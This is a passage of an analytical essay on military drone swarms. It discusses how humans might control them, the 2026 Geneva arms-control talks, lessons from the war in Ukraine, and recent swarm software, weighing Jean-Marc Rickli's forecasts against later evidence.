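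Scharre hoped that drones could identify targets more reliably by voting. If five drones are each right nine times out of ten and make their mistakes independently, the majority is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. But five drones running the same algorithm and viewing the same bus in the same light may well make the same mistake. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is wrong 10 per cent of the time, as often as a single drone. Rickli worried about cheap copying because it puts weapons in more hands, but it also reproduces an algorithm's errors in every drone that runs it.

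### Controlling the swarm as a whole

Merel Ekelhof and Giacomo Persi Paoli, who wrote the UNIDIR study, accept that nobody can steer every drone in a swarm and think trying would be counterproductive. They want people to control the swarm as a whole. People give it orders and choose whether it distributes tasks through one lead drone, through several squad leaders or among all its members. They can also choose in advance how the drones will agree on which drone does what, for instance by following a leader, voting or holding a kind of auction. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli grant that human control may be absent in some circumstances but deny that swarming makes this inevitable.

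Existing weapons offer a model. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019), a paper for a network of European research institutes, compares two American air-defence systems. Before each mission, commanders using the naval system Aegis write a specific doctrine that limits what it may do, and someone must insert a physical key before it can fire. Operators of the land-based Patriot pick from several ready-made modes on a display. Some analysts therefore say that Aegis carries out its commander's intentions, while Patriot carries out those of its designers.

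A commander could limit a swarm in the same way, by mission, area, duration and type of target. For example, the commander might order it to attack any radar transmitting inside a certain ten-kilometre square during the next twenty minutes, and then to land. The commander would make one decision for all hundred drones before launch, so numbers and speed would matter less. The limits would not make the swarm's behaviour inside the square predictable, but they would restrict the harm it could cause.

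How well this works depends on the target and the place. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains that older automatic defences raised fewer concerns because they fire at simple targets, such as incoming shells, and the user is close enough to notice a change and switch them off. A swarm hunting radars over empty country also has simple targets, but its user is not nearby. A swarm looking for fighters in a distant town has neither advantage, and the reply to Krieg and Rickli is weakest in that case.

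Some limits also survive jamming better than others. Every drone carries a clock, so it can obey a time limit alone, and it can respect a boundary as long as it knows its own position. A limit on the group, such as ten strikes in total, fails if the drones cannot communicate, because they must count one another's attacks. The commander can avoid this problem by arming only ten drones, but has no similar substitute for an order to stop. If a school bus enters the square after launch and the radio link is down, the commander must rely on the drones to recognise it.

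Verbruggen identifies a trade-off that affects the whole case for cheap swarms. A swarm with a central leader is easier to plan for but suffers if it loses that leader, while a decentralised swarm resists jamming best but is the hardest to predict. Simple, cheap drones are harder still to control because they have poorer sensors and processors. She adds that people who only supervise machines get bored, and need time to understand a problem before they can take over. Most of their influence would therefore come before launch.

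Hälterlein (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, doubts that engineers can remove the unpredictability. He argues that a swarm modelled on nature has nature's risks as well as its advantages, because both come from self-organisation. He finds that the US military is responding by moving towards looser, less direct command, with swarms operating at what complexity scientists call the "edge of chaos", where a system keeps its structure but can still adapt.

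If Hälterlein is right, tight limits make a swarm less useful, but he works from published documents and concepts, so he cannot say by how much. The analogy with nature is also imperfect because, as UNIDIR points out, following Scharre, animal swarms evolve, whereas people design robot swarms and direct them to a task. A designer can accept a less adaptable swarm, but it is harder to say whether armies will do so under enemy fire.

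### The law and the Geneva talks

Cuer asks how the law of war deals with a swarm that is both a means of combat (the weapon) and a method (the way of using it). Verbruggen notes that international law requires states to review new means and methods while developing them. If a swarm is both, a legal review of one drone does not cover a hundred acting together. A software update that changes how the drones divide up targets might need a new review even if the aircraft stay the same.

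Hälterlein wants to go further and rethink a body of law he considers too centred on human beings. The practical problems probably don't require this. A commander who releases an unpredictable swarm over a crowded town has made a human decision, which can be judged under the existing rules.

The states in the CCW have known for a decade that human control of swarms is a problem. The chair of their 2016 meeting wrote in a summary that it was unclear how people could keep meaningful control over swarms of autonomous weapons. At the 2017 meeting, campaigners showed a fictional film about murderous swarms. Even so, UNIDIR judged in 2020 that the talks had dealt with swarms only marginally.

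The review conference of November 2026 debated autonomous weapons of any kind. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account from Geneva, describes how the majority's text was weakened. It first proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both had been removed. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

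Farge reports that the Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the deal a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a country that wanted new law called it "disappointing but could have been much worse". Rickli had little reason to be surprised, since he had written in his 2019 essay that Australia, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United States, among others, had consistently blocked progress towards a ban. Even the strongest protocol on offer would have met only part of his demand, because the CCW covers conventional weapons, not nuclear stability.

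Some observers and former military officials now want states to consider a new process, outside the CCW, in which no single country could veto a treaty. The treaty would not bind countries that stayed out, which would probably include Russia, the United States and Israel, three of the four countries whose swarm experiments Hoepflinger pointed to at Thun.

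## 2022 to 2026: the test in Ukraine and the response to Rickli

At Thun, Rickli's example from an actual war was the battle for Mosul. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave him a much larger case. Two modern armies were soon using almost every kind of drone, and each could jam or shoot down the other's. In April 2024 Rickli and Mantellassi published their study of the war's first two years, based mostly on other people's reports and news coverage.

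Rickli and Mantellassi began with the debate over military AI, in which enthusiasts expect AI to transform war, deniers think it too immature and unreliable, and pragmatists expect more limited change. They do not say which camp they belong to, but they write like pragmatists. They want predictions to rest on how weapons perform against an enemy who fights back, and they admit that one unfinished war supports only limited generalisations. GCSP published the paper in a series that Rickli edits, so publication there is not evidence that outside experts agreed with it.

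### The figures and their dates

The paper's main figures on drones come from other publications, which appeared at different times. Two are from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence institute in London, one is from an article by the researcher Dominika Kunertova, and one is from a Reuters report of President Zelensky's production plans. Only the Reuters figure is specifically about first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera, usually into the target.

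| What the figure measures | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Drones lost, as a share of those used | about 90% | RUSI, November 2022 |
| Average life of a drone | 3 to 6 flights | RUSI, November 2022 |
| Ukraine's drone losses | up to 10,000 a month | RUSI, May 2023 |
| Share of Ukraine's identified targets that drones found | 86% | Kunertova, October 2023 |
| FPV drones Ukraine planned to make in 2024 | 1 million | Reuters, December 2023 |

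The oldest figures, from RUSI's report of November 2022, need the most care because they cover February to July of that year, before FPV attacks became common. Rickli and Mantellassi nevertheless use them to describe how long drones survived in early 2024. If the risk is the same on every flight, a drone that lasts an average of three to six flights has between a one-in-three and a one-in-six chance of being lost on each. Such short lifespans limit what an army can sensibly spend on each aircraft. If the radio and processor a drone needs to join a swarm added $6,000 to its price, they would cost between $1,000 and $2,000 a flight over three to six flights. On an FPV drone that flies once, the whole $6,000 would go on a single attack.

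A million drones a year is about 83,000 a month, more than eight times the monthly losses that RUSI estimated. An FPV drone is a kind of ammunition that Ukraine loses even when the attack succeeds, so the difference does not mean Ukraine expected a huge surplus.

Kunertova's figure of 86 per cent refers to finding targets, not destroying them. According to the paper, artillery caused over 70 per cent of casualties, and drones had their greatest effect by showing gunners where to fire. This was the case in early 2024, before Ukraine had made most of the million drones it planned, and the balance between drones and artillery may have shifted since.

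### What drones could not do

Rickli and Mantellassi conclude that nobody should regard drones as "game changers and determinants of battlefield outcomes in isolation". Their clearest example is the Bayraktar TB2, a large Turkish drone that fires missiles. In the first weeks of the war, TB2s destroyed Russian vehicles and air defences and helped slow the advance on the Zhytomyr front. But the Russian columns had little infantry, air cover or jamming equipment to protect them, and their supply lines were too long. Once the front stabilised and Russia organised its air defences, the TB2 was a slow, low-flying target that cost between $2 million and $10 million.

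Ukraine's offensive in the summer of 2023 was a harder test. Russia had built a 130-kilometre line of trenches, minefields and anti-tank obstacles, and in the first two weeks Ukraine lost up to a fifth of the equipment it committed. Its drones could not clear the mines or hold the ground beyond them. Rickli and Mantellassi argue that Ukraine needed more tanks, mine-clearing equipment and trained soldiers. They seem right about that offensive, but it did not show what many more drones, let alone a swarm, might have achieved, because Ukraine had neither at the time.

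The war at sea fits Rickli's earlier argument better. Ukraine had no working navy, so it built uncrewed boats packed with explosives. They appear to have had a jet-ski engine, a satellite antenna and an infrared camera. With missiles and these boats, Ukraine reportedly destroyed 40 per cent of Russia's naval tonnage in the Black Sea, and its attacks forced Russia to move part of the fleet. Cheap machines helped a weak side deny a strong one free use of the sea. But Rickli and Mantellassi present the boats as an example of cheap commercial technology, not as a swarm.

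Russia soon copied what worked on land. In September 2023 it carried out about 200 FPV strikes to Ukraine's 400, and by early 2024 each side was carrying out about 1,000 a month. Rickli's 2019 essay gives reason to expect such fast copying, although he worried more about armed groups than about major military powers like Russia. The $9 billion Russia had invested in drones since 2014 had not been enough on its own, because its soldiers often had to ask senior officers for permission to strike and could lose the target while they waited. Arquilla and Ronfeldt had warned in 2000 that an army could waste a good weapon because of how it was organised.

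### Swarming with guns

The closest thing to swarming in the paper may be GIS Arta, a Ukrainian application for directing artillery that Rickli and Mantellassi compare to Uber. It takes in data from drones, smartphones, rangefinders and the guns' computers. When someone identifies a target, the software sends the order to fire to the nearest suitable weapon. This cut the time between a request and a shot almost tenfold, so a few guns that kept moving could do the work of a larger force.

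Rickli and Mantellassi do not call Ukraine's use of GIS Arta swarming, but it resembles the tactic Arquilla and Ronfeldt described, in which scattered units share information, concentrate their fire on one point and disperse again. If it counts, Ukraine had a working form of swarming before it had drone swarms. People still aim and fire the guns. Soldiers reportedly upload much of the network's data by hand, and small units and their headquarters can end up with different pictures of the same battle.

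### From jamming to swarms

Rickli and Mantellassi still think the war is creating the conditions for swarms. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so both armies want drones that can finish an attack alone. Drones are also getting cheaper, and armies want to overwhelm defences with large numbers of them, including models such as the Shahed 136, a long-range Iranian drone that crashes into its target.

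A hundred Shaheds on preset routes are still massed drones rather than a swarm, because they don't communicate with one another. Jamming is a reason to do without a remote pilot, but it can also disrupt the signals between drones in a swarm, so an army might prefer drones that each attack alone. Swarms become attractive only if the drones can coordinate despite jamming and if coordination produces enough extra hits to justify the effort.

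The paper makes two different claims about cost. Falling prices help to bring swarms closer, but Rickli and Mantellassi also expect better defences to force armies to buy more advanced electronics, which will make drones dearer. That was Hagström's objection at Thun. They think this contest will strengthen the demand for swarms too, because a drone that can work without a radio link to its pilot is harder to stop. The claims are compatible if one looks at the cost of a hit instead of the price of a drone:

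cost per hit = price of a drone ÷ share of drones that hit

Suppose, with invented prices, that a simple drone costs $500 and hits one time in ten because of jamming, so each hit costs $5,000. A drone with better electronics costs $1,500 but hits half the time, so each hit costs $3,000. The more expensive drone costs less per hit until the enemy cuts its success rate below 30 per cent.

The success rate of FPV flights also depends on the pilot, ranging from 10 to 80 per cent according to Rickli and Mantellassi. A pilot at the bottom of that range needs eight times as many drones as one at the top for the same number of hits. Software that let a novice fly like an expert would therefore save many drones, even if it did not coordinate them.

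### Saker Scout and Lancet

Two drones in the paper come closest to being autonomous weapons. The first is Ukraine's Saker Scout, which can find, identify and attack 64 types of Russian military object on its own. Rickli and Mantellassi write that Ukraine has "reportedly" used it without human control when jamming cut off the operator. They rely on two articles by the journalist David Hambling from October 2023. The claim in one headline is only that such drones "may be" killing without oversight.

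The other is a new version of Russia's Lancet, a drone that searches an area before diving at a target. The paper cites a Kyiv Independent report that this version can fly in swarms and choose its own targets. A reported ability is weaker evidence than use in combat, and Rickli and Mantellassi warn that it is hard to establish how autonomous any weapon is. An endnote mentions the earlier case of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that, according to a disputed UN report, pursued fighters in Libya on its own.

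Even if both accounts are true, Saker Scout shows autonomy in a single drone, and only the Lancet report concerns a swarm. Rickli and Mantellassi therefore conclude that "true" swarming "remains elusive for now", although its separate elements are starting to appear. They also expect autonomy to spread, because in an intense war battlefield pressures outweigh ethical and legal restraint. If drones that choose their own targets visibly succeed in Ukraine and no international rules stop them, other armies will want them too.

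### What remained of the argument from Thun

The 2024 paper repeats Rickli's claim that cheap drones help the weaker side, but adds that the advantage lasts until the enemy adapts. Sulmoni's account of the 2018 talk does not include this condition. Many of Ukraine's early successes came in what Rickli and Mantellassi call "permissive" environments, where the Russians had left themselves exposed. The same condition applies to Mosul, where Iraqi troops had little experience of attack by small drones.

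Swarming has a much smaller place in the paper than it had at Thun, appearing only as a likely consequence of other trends. Rickli and Mantellassi do not repeat the forecast that swarming would bring more conflict, and they drop the list of five ways of using force. The war gives little reason to restore that list. Russia's Shahed and missile attacks on Ukraine's power supply were what Pape called punishment, and Ukraine's attacks on the Black Sea Fleet were denial. Drones served both purposes but did not add a new way of using force.

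Rickli had also said at Thun that swarming already existed in cyber attacks. The nearest case in Ukraine is the "IT Army", a volunteer force that the government created at the start of the war. Its Telegram channel had up to 300,000 users, though far fewer probably took part. A core team housed by the Ukrainian authorities coordinates its loosely organised members, who have defaced the website of the Russian company Gazprom and overloaded booking services for trains and flights. Rickli and Mantellassi call it a perfect example of surrogate warfare, whatever its practical effect. But they find that cyber attacks by either side did little to decide the fighting, so the case is a discouraging precedent for drone swarms.

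### Swarm software after 2024

By early 2026 at least one company was saying that swarm strikes were happening at the front. Auterion makes operating software for drones, including strike drones in Ukraine. Its chief executive, Lorenz Meier, said in The National's *Ukraine's drone war ignites European production drive* (2026) that a human operator still chooses the target and decides to engage it. If jamming then cuts the video signal, a human pilot would lose the target, but the drone continues and hits it. Meier said the system was still new but appearing on the front line, and that this degree of automation was "enabling now swarms strikes" and much denser drone warfare.

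Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon under the UN draft's definition, because a person has selected the target. Its ability to finish an attack alone lets one operator launch several drones in quick succession, but that ability by itself would produce massed drones rather than a swarm. Auterion sells separate software for swarming. In a live-fire test that Resilience Media reported, this software coordinated several drones on their targets, and the company called the test a step towards "one-operator" control of many weapons in a single engagement.

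Meier's statements are better evidence than anything Rickli had in 2018, and they suggest that the verdict of April 2024 is out of date. But Meier is describing a product he sells. The word "swarm" is also used loosely. Table.Media's *Drone warfare* (2026) notes in a caption that drones photographed during the German defence minister's visit to a laboratory in Erding were not a swarm just because they flew side by side.

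Meier's plans may matter more for Rickli's argument about copying. He told Resilience Media that Auterion wanted swarms to combine drones from different manufacturers, using a common layer of software and electronics that a user can add. This layer does in advance much of the practical work that Chertoff expected to hold armed groups back, so it makes swarm software easier to adapt to another aircraft. Auterion can choose its customers, and governments can restrict its exports, but if the software leaked or a less careful company sold something similar, a group without its own engineers would have much less left to do.

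The same technology is also moving into defence. Biggs (2026), in *Auterion's CEO on drone warfare, interceptors, and the operating system for autonomy*, reports that Auterion is adapting its work on strike drones in Ukraine for interceptors meant to stop incoming drones and "eventually" drone swarms. If these interceptors are cheap enough, they could remove the attacker's cost advantage.

### Rickli's work since the Geneva Paper

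Rickli's later publications deal with emerging technology more broadly. In *The Weaponization of Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on Global Risk*, Rickli and Vllasi (2025) cover biotechnology and quantum computing as well as AI. They argue that a state-centred view of security is inadequate for these technologies, particularly as non-state actors gain access to them. They thus return to the warning Rickli gave the UN meeting in 2015. The war in Ukraine had given him little evidence on this point, because the main users of drones there were two states, although volunteers and private companies helped them.

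Rickli next wrote about AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. He and Knappe wrote *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, a GCSP paper that the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium dates to April 2026. The paper calls on those who want to use agents to balance autonomy against security, and on regulators to act while the technology is still young, before anyone deploys it at scale.

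That advice fits the lesson he and Mantellassi drew from Ukraine. If the pressure of war overrides restraint, governments have their best chance to agree on limits before armies depend on a technology. They may already have missed much of that chance for drones that attack without a pilot. Armies have less experience with swarms, so rules for them might still come early enough, but jamming would make autonomy attractive in swarms as it does in single drones.

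### The response

Few writers have answered Rickli by name on swarms. Chertoff took up his warning about armed groups, but the published reviews of his work, including Williams's, concern *Surrogate Warfare*. Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to his claim that swarming is a fifth way of using force, probably because he made it in a talk that survives only in Sulmoni's report.

The debate over drone swarms extends beyond Rickli. Hälterlein describes a military vision in which swarms form the leading edge of battle and may make earlier methods of war obsolete. Sceptics object that supporters of this vision overrate what autonomous swarms can do, overlook how much swarms would rely on other weapons, and wrongly assume that swarms must favour the attacker.

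In 2024, the sceptics had the stronger case about what drone swarms could do. Even Rickli and his co-author found no true swarm in Ukraine, the largest drone war yet fought. Meier's account from the front partly weakens the sceptics' case. His software can guide drones to a target and coordinate an attack, but a person still picks the target, which Boulanin at Thun had considered the hardest task.

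The point about other weapons is stronger. Ukraine's drones found targets for its guns, but its army still needed infantry to take and hold ground. A swarm would not remove that need. Small drones also have short ranges, so soldiers, vehicles or larger aircraft must carry them to the battlefield. A defender may be able to destroy these carriers on the way, even if it could not stop a hundred drones in the air.

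Rickli's forecast of more conflict depends most on whether swarms favour the attacker. In the ground war in Ukraine, drones have often helped the defender. Rickli and Mantellassi found that constant surveillance made it hard to gather a large force or surprise anyone, and that drones had contributed to "freezing" the front line. A defending swarm might make invasion harder still, since it could watch more ground and strike an advancing column from several sides. But this protection applies mainly against an enemy who wants territory. Swarms might make bombardment easier, because an attacker who only wants to wreck a power station has no ground to hold afterwards and can choose the time and place, while the defender must guard every power station in the country.
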